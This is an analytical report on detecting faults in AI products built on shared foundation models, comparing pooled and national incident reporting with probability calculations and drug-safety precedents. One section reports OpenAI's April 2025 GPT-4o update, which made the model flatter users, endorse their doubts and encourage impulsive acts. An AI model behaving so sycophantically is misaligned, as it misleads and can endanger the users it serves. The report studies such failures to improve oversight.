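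Products built on the same model should be more alike than products built on different ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. The errors in two separate answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, where 1 is a perfect correlation. For answers from different models, the range was 0.37 to 0.60. Larger commercial models may be more alike than these small ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The objection about difficulty applies here too, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong.

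Correlation matters in practice because many developers use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often both will accept the same false claim. If the first accepts a share p₁ of false claims, the second accepts a share p₂, and their errors correlate at ρ, the rate is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model checks another and each accepts 10% of false claims, both will accept 1% of them when their errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.26, the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between different model families using one method, both will accept 3.3%. With 0.36, their average within a family, the figure is 4.2%. If the two models make identical errors, it is 10%, and the second model catches none of the first's errors. In their tests of 15 models, choosing a checker from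 another family made little difference to how often both were wrong. Under one method of reading the models' judgements, both were wrong 8.9% of the time across families and 9.8% within them. Under another method, the rate was higher across families. Errors that both models accept trigger no alert, so the deployer has nothing to report unless a person notices them.

None of these benchmarks measures real-world harm or how often a nurse or a recruiter would miss a shared error. They also ask every model the same questions, whereas a hospital and a bank ask different ones. Most importantly, they measure a model's constant weaknesses rather than faults that begin with an update. The best evidence on those faults comes from developers.

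### Developers' accounts of their own faults

In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, so eager to please that it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, staff monitoring early use and feedback could see that something was wrong. They changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

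Three days is fast, but warning signs had appeared before the release. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI instead relied on its automated tests, which looked good, and on the small group of users who tried the update and seemed to like it. None of its release tests measured sycophancy. This kind of failure is hard to detect for any system that depends on complaints, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain. The case also concerns a single product that OpenAI runs itself, so it is weak evidence of how quickly other companies would have recognised the same change in their own products.

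The three faults that Anthropic found in its Claude service in the summer of 2025 come closer to a failure across deployers. Businesses can use Claude through Anthropic's own interface, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and the faults affected the three platforms to different degrees.

| Fault | Began | Where it appeared | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August; much worse from 29 August | Sonnet 4 on all three platforms | From 4 September; Vertex AI by 16 September, Bedrock later |
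| Foreign characters or obvious coding errors appeared in answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own interface | 2 September |
| The system sometimes dropped the likeliest next word | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and perhaps Sonnet 4, on Anthropic's own interface | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

In the worst hour, on 31 August, the first fault affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4. On Bedrock the peak was 0.18%, and on Vertex AI the share stayed below 0.0004%. One hospital might therefore have had a serious problem while another, whose product used the same version of the model on a different platform, had almost none. The effects also varied among users of the same platform. If a person's first request went to the wrong server, their follow-ups would probably go there too, so a few people got repeated bad answers while others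 noticed nothing.

Anthropic tests changes on benchmarks and on small groups of users before a full release. Those tests missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day the company changed how it spread traffic between servers. Engineers did not connect the two at first because the change was routine. The first fix came 30 days after the first fault began, even though the company held the complaints, the model and the record of changes.

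Deployers had much less information than Anthropic's engineers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quoted the company's public notice on 9 September that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its *Model output quality* log (2025) only on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault affecting that model began. A company whose product ran on Opus 3 could reasonably have concluded from the earlier notices that its problem had another cause.

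In spring 2026 the company had the opposite difficulty. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, complained that the model had got worse, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the products around the model:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. It restored the old setting on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
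- On 16 April it told the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The overlapping changes again looked like one vague decline. At first, neither the company's internal use nor its tests reproduced the problems. Other companies' products that used the same models through the ordinary interface were unaffected. An authority that grouped incident reports by model alone might have blamed the model and warned the wrong companies.

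These accounts come from companies that chose to publish them, and they cannot include faults that nobody recognised. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) analysed a broader sample in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, using incident records from June 2020 to February 2024 at Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers. As noted earlier, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors' alarms about generative AI were false 11.0% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the other services.

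Nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. The people who reported incidents included Microsoft's own engineers, so the 38.3% does not measure how often customers noticed first. But part of the gap may last, because a monitor that counts failed requests would miss most cases where the service returns a bad answer without any technical error, or where its content filter malfunctions. Such cases made up 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers studied closely.

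### Why reports of one fault may not match

Developers have monitors that check what a model writes. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers, from filters that act immediately to slower reviews of stored logs. These layers mostly check for harmful content or breaches of the developer's policies. A politely worded answer that gives the wrong dose may be neither, so the developer could process every faulty answer and still depend on a deployer to report the problem.

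A deployer's report will reflect its own product as well as the model. In one test, a two-sentence instruction from Anthropic to keep answers short lowered performance by 3%, and deployers routinely write similar instructions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that one model's errors did not detectably cluster when it answered questions independently. They did cluster when a run of questions shared the same random starting point or the same worked examples in the prompt. A company that puts identical examples before every request could therefore produce a cluster of errors that looks like a fault in the model but doesn't affect other companies.

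Filters can make a fault even harder to recognise. If an update makes a model suggest dangerous doses, one company's product may show them to the user while another's blocks the answer and displays an error message. The first company would report a safety problem, and the second would report a loss of service, if it reported anything.

The model's name may not help much, even where a form has a field for it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, all under the same name, and did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A report that gave only the name "GPT-4o" would not have shown whether the failure came before or after that update. In the Anthropic case, an analyst would also have needed to know which platform the product used. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*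 (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared how 38 models responded to ordinary chat prompts and found that models with similarly structured responses were somewhat more likely to share wrong answers on unrelated tests. An authority might use such a comparison to help guess which products share a model when reports don't identify it, but the association is modest, and a deployer's own instructions could obscure it.

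Some faults also disappear before anyone can examine them. Of the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, 19.7% ended without any repair, and engineers dealt with another 15.2% by restoring an earlier version. If an official reads a hospital's report a month later and asks the vendor to reproduce the error, the product may by then be working normally.

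## Calculation and simulation of split and pooled reports

Even if every hospital files a report that names the model, dividing the reports among national authorities leaves each authority with fewer to compare. Elementary probability gives a rough idea of how much this hinders detection. The examples below use ten countries with equal numbers of reports and assume that reports arrive randomly and independently. The number arriving in a given period then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts. The rates are invented, but the same formulas work with other rates.

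### A rare failure that is easy to recognise

Suppose an update makes several hospital note-taking tools insert the name of a drug that does not exist. No earlier product did this, so every such report comes from the fault. The ten countries together produce one report every two days, or 0.05 a day each. An office starts a review once it has three reports.

If an office receives m reports on average by a certain day, the chance that it has two or fewer is:

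e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2)

This chance falls to one half when m is 2.67. A central body that receives 0.5 reports a day reaches that point after 5.3 days. A single national authority, with a tenth of the reports, takes 53 days.

However, only one of the ten authorities has to notice. The chance that none of them has three reports yet falls to 50% when each has a 93.3% chance of holding two or fewer, because 0.933^10 is about 0.5. That happens when m is 0.925, which takes 18.5 days. By then the authorities hold about nine reports between them.

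| Who waits for a third report | Median wait |
|---|---|
| A central body that receives every report | 5.3 days |
| The first of ten national authorities to have three | 18.5 days |
| Any particular national authority | 53 days |

The tenfold loss therefore applies only if the authorities do not talk to each other. If the first one to notice tells the rest, detection takes about three and a half times as long as with pooled reports, or 13 days longer. With 27 equal countries, the number in the EU, the first authority would notice after about 34 days.

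National authorities could recover most of the loss by starting a review at the second similar report, which one of the ten would have after 8.4 days. Two reports of the same imaginary drug are convincing evidence of a fault, but with a vaguer fault, pairs of similar reports would often occur by chance.

They could also forward every report to a central body, which would need 5.3 days plus the forwarding time. This is faster than waiting for the first national authority only if forwarding takes less than about 13 days. If forwarding took 40 days, as in the earlier hypothetical timetable, the central body would receive its third report on about day 45, and by then at least one national authority would almost certainly have noticed.

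Suppressing small counts, as HERON-UK's members do, could be even worse. If each authority shared its total only once it reached five, the central body would typically receive nothing for 43 days, by which time the authorities would together hold about 21 reports.

### A common symptom

Most symptoms are less distinctive. Suppose note-taking tools sometimes leave a line out of a patient's notes, and hospitals in ten countries report 100 such omissions in an ordinary month, 10 in each country. A faulty update adds 30 reports a month, three in each country.

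Poisson counts typically vary by about the square root of their average. The pooled total varies by about 10 around its average of 100, so 30 extra reports are unusual. A national count varies by about three around its average of 10, so three extra reports are within its usual monthly variation.

Suppose the central body raises an alarm when it receives at least 130 reports in a month. Without the fault, the chance of a false alarm in a given month is 0.23%. With the fault, reports average 130 a month, and the alarm goes off in 51% of months.

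For a fair comparison, the ten national authorities together should raise false alarms about as often as a single authority that pools their reports. If each sets its threshold at 23 reports, any one of them reaches it by chance in 0.03% of ordinary months, and at least one of the ten does so in 0.30%. With the fault, each authority receives 13 reports a month on average and reaches the threshold in 0.76% of months, and at least one of the ten does so in 7.4%.

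If the fault continued and each office judged each month separately, the central body would have about an even chance of noticing it in the first month. The national authorities would need about nine months to reach the same chance. All of them would do better if they combined evidence over several months.

If each authority lowered its threshold to 18 reports, at least one would notice the fault in 69% of months, but at least one would also raise a false alarm in 13% of ordinary months. These figures are for a single symptom. An office that tracked a thousand symptoms would have about two false alarms a month even at a false-alarm rate of 0.23% per symptom.

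### A fault in one country

Now suppose the update damages only the model's Polish. Poland normally has 10 reports of omitted lines a month, and the fault adds 12. Polish reports then average 22 a month and reach the Polish authority's threshold of 23 in 44% of months. The pooled total rises only from 100 to 112 on average and reaches 130 in 5% of months. The other countries' reports mask the Polish signal, an effect that researchers have also measured in drug safety databases.

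Which arrangement does better depends on how widely the reports are spread across countries. The table below again uses 30 extra reports a month, divided equally among different numbers of countries. The pooled total has a 51% chance of triggering an alarm in every row.

| Countries that share the 30 extra reports | Chance that at least one national authority raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | Over 99% |
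| 2 | 90% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 40% |
| 5 | 26% |
| 10 | 7% |

Statisticians who study "change detection", the problem of noticing quickly that a stream of data has changed, have found the same pattern. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (Yang, Eckley and Fearnhead, 2024) reviews the two usual ways of combining many streams. Adding up the evidence works best when most streams change, and watching only the most extreme stream works best when few do. In theory, the dividing line is around the square root of the number of streams. For ten countries that is about three, which fits the table, but the match is partly luck because the theory concerns very large numbers of streams.

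This also helps to reconcile two results about acting on the first local alarm. Hadjiliadis, Zhang and Poor (2008), in *One shot schemes for decentralized quickest change detection*, prove that this rule detects a change as quickly as pooling does when delay is measured in the worst case and false alarms are extremely rare. *Bandwidth and Energy Efficient Decentralized Sequential Change Detection* (2012) describes the same rule as suboptimal. In the examples here, waiting for the first national alarm adds no delay if one country has all the extra reports, but adds a lot if all ten share them.

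If every report names its country, a central body can use both methods, testing the ten national counts as well as the total. Its chance of a false alarm is then at most about 0.5% a month. Masking is therefore a reason to record the country and test each country's count separately, but a weak reason to keep the reports in separate places.

A central body can also group reports in ways that no national authority can. Some of Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected customers on one platform much more than those on others. If a platform has a few customers in every country, reports of a fault there would make up a small share of each national count and of the total, and the fault would stand out only when someone grouped the reports by platform.

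Each extra way of sorting reports adds tests that can raise false alarms, but good methods can limit how much this delays detection. *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data* (2015) calculates how the shortest achievable delay depends on the fraction of streams that change. When that fraction is fairly small, the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of streams. Detection would therefore slow only gradually as more unaffected countries were included in the search.

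### What the central body needs to receive

Radar engineers faced a similar choice between sending all their data and sending summaries. *Wireless Sensors in Distributed Detection Applications* (Chamberland and Veeravalli, 2007) describes how the high cost of transferring data led designers in the 1980s to compress it at each radar station. It credits Tenney and Sandell (1981) with the founding work of the field, now called decentralised detection. Their paper, *Detection with Distributed Sensors*, extended statistical testing to several sensors that share a task.

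*Decentralized Detection*, a 1993 survey chapter by Tsitsiklis, sets out the standard model. Each sensor makes an observation and reduces it to one of a few possible messages, which may be just "yes" or "no". A "fusion centre" then decides from the messages whether an event has occurred. A centre with the original observations could always do at least as well, because it could work out the messages itself.

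The omitted lines show how much information the messages can lose. Suppose each of ten national authorities sends "yes" when it has 12 or more reports in a month, and the central body raises an alarm when at least eight send "yes".

| What each authority sends | Alarm in a month with the fault | False alarm in an ordinary month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until it reaches its own threshold of 23 | 7% | 0.30% |
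| "Yes" at 12 or more; the central body acts on eight | 25% | 0.17% |
| Its monthly count | 51% | 0.23% |

A national authority would have 12 or more reports in 30% of ordinary months, so its "yes" would be nearly useless as a warning in its own country. As Tsitsiklis points out about the model, the best messages for the centre can be "very poor when viewed as local decisions". If the law required national authorities to forward only the cases they considered serious, the centre would not receive this weak evidence.

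Sending the monthly count loses nothing in this example, because the central body only needs the total. Distributed analysis would work this way, and the original reports could stay in each country. But all ten authorities must first agree to count omitted lines. Someone probably has to read the complaints to discover that scattered ones describe the same new problem.

A middle course is to forward evidence only when it is moderately strong. In Yang and colleagues' proposed method, each sensor compares recent data with its past average and sends the result only if it passes a low local threshold. The centre then adds up these results. In simulations, this performed nearly as well as sending everything, with much less communication. However, their model assumes that messages reach the centre immediately, and how long AI incident reports take to forward is one of the main uncertainties.

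Passing reports along a chain is riskier than sending them directly to a centre. Tsitsiklis also considers a chain in which each sensor combines its own observation with a yes-or-no message from the sensor before it and passes on a single yes or no. If no single observation can be decisive, the chance of error at the end never falls below a certain level, however long the chain, whereas with direct reporting to a centre it shrinks exponentially as the number of sensors grows. Incident reports follow such a chain when a hospital tells its vendor, the vendor tells a ministry, and the ministry tells Brussels. The comparison is limited because real reporting chains are short, and a chain of two does at least as well as two sensors that report to a centre with no data of its own.

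*Decentralized detection in sensor network architectures with feedback* (Kreidl, Tsitsiklis and Zoumpoulis, 2011) proves that sharing messages among sensors does not improve the rate at which errors shrink as the network grows. With only ten national authorities, consulting each other before they send their messages might still help a little.

Common criteria have somewhat better support. *Decentralized Detection by a Large Number of Sensors* (Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows that many identical sensors sending yes-or-no messages can all use the same threshold with almost no loss. With only a few sensors, different thresholds can be better, even if the sensors are identical.

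### Several offices that can each make mistakes

The calculations so far treat an alarm as automatic, but in practice an official decides whether a set of reports deserves an investigation. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how firms and bureaucracies combine the judgements of fallible people when choosing projects. In a "polyarchy", a project that one screener rejects can go to another, and one acceptance is enough. In a "hierarchy", a second screener sees only projects the first has approved, so both must accept.

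If each screener accepts a project with probability p, a polyarchy of two accepts it with probability p(2 − p) and a hierarchy with probability p². The polyarchy's probability is higher by 2p(1 − p), whether the project is good or bad. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that polyarchies accept more bad projects and hierarchies reject more good ones.

For incident reporting, the "project" is a possible signal, and accepting it means opening an investigation. Suppose a national authority and a central body each recognise 60% of real common causes and mistake 10% of coincidences for common causes. Suppose also that 10 out of 1,000 possible signals have a real common cause.

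| Arrangement | Real signals investigated | Coincidences investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Either office can open an investigation | 8.4 of 10 | 188 of 990 |
| The central body sees only what the national authority forwards | 3.6 of 10 | 10 of 990 |

With simultaneous filing, both offices see the reports and either could act. Federated reporting works like the second row if the national authority chooses which cases to forward. Whether finding about five more real faults is worth 178 more wasted investigations depends on how much harm a missed fault does. Similarly, in the Sah and Stiglitz model, the polyarchy improves relative to the hierarchy as good projects become more common, or more valuable compared with the damage from bad ones.

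This argument does not apply to ten national authorities that each see only their own reports. In the model, every screener can examine the same project. None of the ten authorities can examine the whole set of omitted lines, so they find the fault in only 7% of months.

The benefit also shrinks if both offices tend to miss the same cases, perhaps because they use the same form, which has no field for the model. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for shared errors gives a 28% chance that both miss a real signal, so together they would catch 72% of real signals instead of 84%.

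Arrangements between these extremes are possible. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, by Sah and Stiglitz (1988), examines how many members of a committee should have to agree before it accepts a project. The rule that eight of ten authorities must say "yes" about the omitted lines is a rule of this kind. Requiring fewer would catch more faults but raise more false alarms.

### Unequal countries, linked reports and missing reports

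National authorities take longest to detect the rare failure when every country produces an equal share of the reports. If one country produced half of the reports about the imaginary drug and the other nine shared the rest, the first authority to receive three reports would typically do so after about 10 days instead of 18.5. If a developer released an update in one country first, all the reports would come from there, and that country's authority would notice the failure as quickly as a central body.

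Differences between countries also complicate pooling. Thirty omitted lines may be normal in one country and alarming in another with fewer hospitals or less reporting. *Higher-criticism for sparse multi-stream change-point detection* (2024) proposes calculating how surprising each stream's recent data are within that stream, then checking centrally for more surprises than chance would produce. The method suits streams with different normal levels and doesn't require knowing in advance which few have changed.

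Linked reports are a bigger difficulty for the central body. Pooling reduces random variation that is independent in each country, but not variation that all countries share, such as when a news story prompts hospitals everywhere to report omissions. Suppose the normal rate of omitted lines rises and falls by about 10% in all ten countries together. The pooled alarm at 130 would then go off falsely in about 2% of ordinary months instead of 0.23%. To bring false alarms back down, the central body would have to raise its threshold to about 144, which would let it detect the fault in only about a fifth of months.

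The national authorities' combined false-alarm rate would rise much less, from 0.3% to about 0.6%, because random variation within each country is already large. Formal theory is of limited help here because, as Tsitsiklis notes, finding the best rules is computationally intractable even for two sensors unless observations are assumed to be independent. A simple check for duplicates would still catch some errors. For example, three reports from one hospital about one patient should count as one.

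Missing reports and failed matches have the same effect in these calculations, because an unrecognised report adds nothing to the count. If half of the reports about the imaginary drug go missing everywhere, every waiting time doubles. The same loss harms detection of the common symptom more. With only half of the ordinary and extra reports, the central body's chance of noticing the omitted lines falls from 51% to about 21%, and the national authorities' chance falls from 7% to about 3%.

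The comparison changes if the central body loses more reports than the national authorities do. Companies may report less to a distant office, or its analysts may fail to match complaints in ten languages. For the imaginary drug, the central body would have to lose about 71% of the reports that national authorities receive before the first national authority became faster. For the omitted lines, the figure is roughly four-fifths. Losses on that scale are possible, because the forms and faults described earlier suggest that matching will often be poor.

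### A simulation of the queue

A supervisor may also receive more reports than it can handle. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca, 2025) simulates this situation. Gómez and Fernández Llorca work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. All three researchers expect the number of reports to grow, partly because the monthly count of incidents and hazards in the OECD's news-based monitor rose from about 20 in 2018 to a peak of 844 in early 2024.

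In the simulation, reports come from three sources at different average rates: 25 a month from ordinary users, 12 from organised public testing and five from experts. Each report has a cost of review, a potential damage, and an "accessibility" between 0 and 1, which measures how easily someone could encounter or exploit the problem. The simulation calculates a priority score from the last two:

priority = log(1 + accessibility × damage)

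The logarithm stops a few extreme cases from dominating the queue. Experts' reports take more work to review and tend to describe problems that are more damaging and harder to encounter.

| Policy | How the supervisor chooses | What it tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | In order of arrival | Severe risks that arrive behind minor ones |
| Random | By chance, as a control | Severe risks, since it takes no account of severity |
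| Priority | Highest score first | Widespread problems that ordinary users report |
| Diversity | High scores, balanced across types of risk | Some of the same problems, despite the wider coverage |

The priority and diversity policies handled severe risks better, especially those that experts had identified. Cebrian and colleagues warn that neglecting ordinary users' reports could create a feedback loop in which users see no response and stop reporting, so the supervisor learns even less about their problems. Deployers might also stop reporting if a central body never answered them.

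The experts' advantage is partly built into the simulation, which gives their reports higher typical damage. Cebrian and colleagues chose the settings to broadly resemble earlier studies. They also tested the policies on real data, including more than a million conversations with ChatGPT, of which over 150,000 contained risky content. Those conversations involve one company's product and are not incident reports from different deployers.

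The simulation uses a single queue, so it does not compare central with national reporting. It also generates reports independently, so a faulty update never produces a cluster of reports. Its score ignores how many other reports resemble the one being rated. A report of an omitted line, with a damage of 120 and an accessibility of 0.7, would score 4.4, while an expert's warning with a damage of 800 and an accessibility of 0.3 would score 5.5. The omitted line would still score 4.4 if 130 hospitals reported it in the same month.

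## Drug safety databases, national and pooled

Those calculations used invented rates, but drug regulators have real data. For more than fifty years, national authorities have collected reports of suspected side effects and sent copies to international databases, so the same evidence can be studied country by country or pooled. Drugs are a fairly close parallel to foundation models because dozens of companies may sell products with the same active substance, and an analyst reading complaints about different brands has to recognise the ingredient they share.

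### From thalidomide to a world database

A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Taken in early pregnancy, it caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. A doctor in West Germany and another in Australia independently recognised the cause in 1961. The warning was slow to cross borders. The maker withdrew the drug in West Germany that November, but it stayed on sale in Canada until the following March and in Japan for several months after that.

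The World Health Organization (WHO) set up its international drug monitoring programme in 1968 so that countries would share concerns about drug safety, as *Paediatric safety signals identified in VigiBase* recounts. National centres collect reports and send copies to VigiBase, a database that the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. By January 2026, VigiBase held 44 million reports from 160 countries, according to *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*. Analysts at Uppsala regularly search the whole database without suspecting a particular drug in advance.

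Drug safety reporting is federated, with national centres forwarding reports to a central pool, VigiBase, but some reports never reach it. Iran's national centre received 11,968 reports in 2017 and sent only 43.8% to VigiBase, after staff removed duplicates, errors and reports in which they saw no causal link, according to *Evaluation of Pharmacovigilance System in Iran*. Removing duplicates is useful, but an official who judges causes one case at a time may discard weak evidence that a central body could have used. Other countries may forward a larger share.

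Pooling also lets analysts use the spread of reports across countries as evidence. A pattern in several countries is less likely to come from one clinic's habits, and no national authority could check for this in its own reports alone. Caster, Sandberg and colleagues (2017), in *vigiRank for statistical signal detection in pharmacovigilance*, tested a scoring method based partly on this spread and on how complete and recent the reports are. They examined newer drugs and serious reactions with at most 30 reports worldwide, from at least two countries.

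### Disproportionality analysis

A database of side effects records few people who took a drug and had none, so analysts cannot calculate the drug's risk from the reports. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The table below gives invented figures for a sleeping pill and fainting in a database of 100,000 reports.

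| | Reports of fainting | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The sleeping pill | 20 | 980 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 |

The reporting odds ratio divides the odds of fainting among the pill's reports by the odds among all other reports:

(20 / 980) ÷ (500 / 98,500) = 4.02

The 95% confidence interval, which allows for chance, runs from 2.6 to 6.3. A common rule flags a drug and a reaction for review if at least three reports mention both and the lower end of the interval is above 1, so this pair qualifies. The ratio does not measure absolute risk or establish a cause, as *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer*, which uses this method, notes.

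If these reports came equally from ten countries, each country would have two reports of fainting among its 100 reports about the pill. The ratio would still be 4.02, but the interval would run from 0.96 to 16.8, so no country would flag the pair. Pooling can also hide a local problem. If one country had five reports of fainting and the other nine had four between them, the ratio would be 10.4 in that country, with an interval well above 1. In the pooled data, the ratio would be only 1.8, with an interval from 0.9 to 3.5.

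Heavy reporting about an unrelated product can also hide a signal. If a vaccination campaign added 10,000 reports to the original table, 2,000 of them about fainting, the pill's ratio would drop from 4.0 to 0.9. This form of masking became a practical concern during the pandemic, and a working group of European regulators has since assessed how much reports about COVID-19 hid other signals.

The method depends on analysts knowing which products contain the same substance. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) keeps a dictionary that records each product's company, country, strength and active ingredients. According to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the dictionary had 1,434,187 entries by the end of 2025, and EMA staff recoded 84,358 medicine and substance names that year. AI regulators seem to have no comparable register linking products to foundation models.

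### Does screening find problems earlier?

The best-known test of earlier detection used EudraVigilance, the EU's database of suspected side effects, run by EMA. In EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010), Yolanda Alvarez and colleagues listed the reactions that regulators had added to the official descriptions of 191 products between September 2003 and March 2007. They then applied a statistic similar to the reporting odds ratio to the old reports to see when it would have flagged each reaction.

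| Result for 405 medically important reactions | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Screening flagged it before the usual methods | 217 | 53.6% |
| Screening flagged it later | 79 | 19.5% |
| Screening did not flag it during the study | 109 | 26.9% |

Screening flagged 217 of the reactions earlier, by an average of 2.45 years. Doing so required further evaluation of 1,561 flags, or 7.2 for each reaction caught early. Screening caught another 188 reactions late or missed them, and the researchers found no clear explanation for 77 of these cases.

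The study that reported the 2.45 years compared statistical screening with the methods regulators already used. It did not compare pooled with national data, so it does not show that a central database produced the benefit. Automated screening of France's national reports also had a large benefit. Among reference signals with more than three reports, the best method flagged 87%, on average 15.8 months before the French committee began to investigate. The studies used different drugs and definitions, so the gap between 2.45 years and 15.8 months is not evidence for or against pooling. A national authority with enough reports can evidently get much of the benefit by screening them systematically.

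In 2015 researchers compared 15 screening rules in seven databases (four belonging to companies, one national and two international), using 220 products and a list of known reactions. According to the summary in *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance*, no rule was consistently best, and performance depended heavily on the database and on the threshold for raising a flag. The choice of statistic mattered little. The researchers measured how many known reactions each rule found and how many of its flags were correct, so their results do not show whether pooling would have saved time.

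### Signals in one database but not another

A follow-up study in five of these databases compared a single calculation on all reports with separate calculations for groups of patients, such as those in one age band or one country. In the large international databases, separate calculations found more of the known reactions, and a smaller share of their flags were false. Age and country or region were the most promising ways to divide the reports. In smaller databases, dividing the reports tended to make the flags more reliable but to miss some reactions. The results support the earlier suggestion that a central body should test each country's reports as well as the total.

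Two national databases can differ considerably in the reactions they flag for the same drug. *Safety profile of entrectinib in NSCLC* screened the American and Japanese databases for reactions to entrectinib, a lung cancer drug. It found 58 statistical signals only in the American data, 23 in both and eight only in the Japanese data. The American database had 1,573 recorded reactions to the drug and the Japanese one had 393, which probably explains much of the difference.

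The eight Japanese signals might reflect different patients or prescribing, local reporting habits, or chance. Statistical choices also matter, since in one set of tests researchers could make 60% of the drug and reaction pairs they studied look either suspicious or unremarkable by changing the model. A reaction that appears in only one database is therefore a reason to look at the cases, which reviewers in Japan may be able to do better than reviewers in the United States.

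### The EU's change of November 2017

Since 22 November 2017, drug companies in the EU have filed reports only with EudraVigilance, which sends a copy to the national authority concerned. Before then, companies in many countries reported to the national authority, which forwarded the reports to EudraVigilance, but requirements varied and companies sometimes had to file the same case in more than one place. In the first year of the new system, EudraVigilance passed on 390,527 company reports, according to EMA's *What's new in Pharmacovigilance?* (2018).

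The new arrangement is the closest of those compared here to simultaneous filing. Doctors and patients still report to national authorities or companies, so the change affected the route of only some reports. In 2018 EudraVigilance received about 1.71 million reports from companies, many about cases outside Europe, and 306,000 from national authorities.

The table below shows the change alongside the surrounding years. Most of the figures come from EMA's *2018 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2019), and the earlier report totals come from Applied Clinical Trials. The number of signals that EMA's safety committee assessed in 2016 was calculated from percentages in the agency's latest annual report.

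| | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports received | About 1.2 million | Nearly 1.5 million | 2.02 million |
| Pairs of possible duplicates that EMA checked | 72,655 | 275,020 | 177,811 |
| Potential signals that EMA reviewed in detail | 2,076 | 2,062 | 2,204 |
| Signals that the safety committee assessed | About 94 | 82 | 114 |

Reports to EudraVigilance rose by 37% in 2018, and those from Europe by 89%. EMA attributes the increase mainly to an EU rule change that required companies and authorities to submit non-serious cases for the first time, so the new reporting route may have contributed little. *The Importance of Direct Patient Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, which reviewed EudraVigilance data from 2012 to 2020, also found that changes in legal duties affected the number of reports.

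The rise from 82 to 114 assessed signals looks more promising. Signals from EMA's own staff accounted for almost all of it, rising from 43 to 74, while those from national authorities rose only from 39 to 40. EMA had new analytical tools as well as more reports, so the reporting route was not the only change. The number of signals the committee assessed then fell to about 97 in 2019, about 81 in 2020 and 60 in 2025. A count of signals is also a poor measure of speed, since regulators could find the same number of problems earlier or later.

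Duplicates are a clearer problem. Citeline's *Pharma's Well-Intentioned 'Improvements' To ICSRs Causing Problems In EudraVigilance* described how companies created extra copies by downloading reports from the new system, tidying them and resubmitting them as improved versions. If a doctor, a patient and a company all report the same case, they can easily trigger a rule that requires only three reports. Duplication increases when databases exchange data. Panajotovikj and Mestres (2026), in *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems*, found about 11.1 million reports that were in both VigiBase and the main American database.

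EMA publishes how often reports meet the legal deadlines of 15 days for serious cases and 90 days for others. In 2025 companies met one deadline for 96.9% of reports and the other for 80.4%. National authorities managed 86.0% and 70.7%. Companies were probably somewhat more punctual overall, but these figures leave out some of the delay that matters most here. When a company passes on a report from another organisation, its deadline runs from the day it received the report, not the day the other organisation did. A report that passes through several organisations can therefore take months to arrive even if each one meets its own deadline.

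EMA presented the change as a success in *New EudraVigilance system improves reporting of side effects*, but the figures it gave were again numbers of reports and signals. No published study seems to have isolated the effect of the new route on detection time. Such a study would need to compare similar drugs before and after the change, using the date of each early report, the date it became searchable in EudraVigilance and the date someone recognised the signal. The EU's experience does show that a central database can take over filing while national authorities still receive their copies.

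### One pool, many analysts

National authorities still do much of the searching in the European system. EMA monitors the medicines that the EU authorises centrally. For each of 1,695 other substances, a lead member state searches EudraVigilance on behalf of all member states. Regulators divide the work by substance, so the analyst responsible for a medicine can look at reports from every country.

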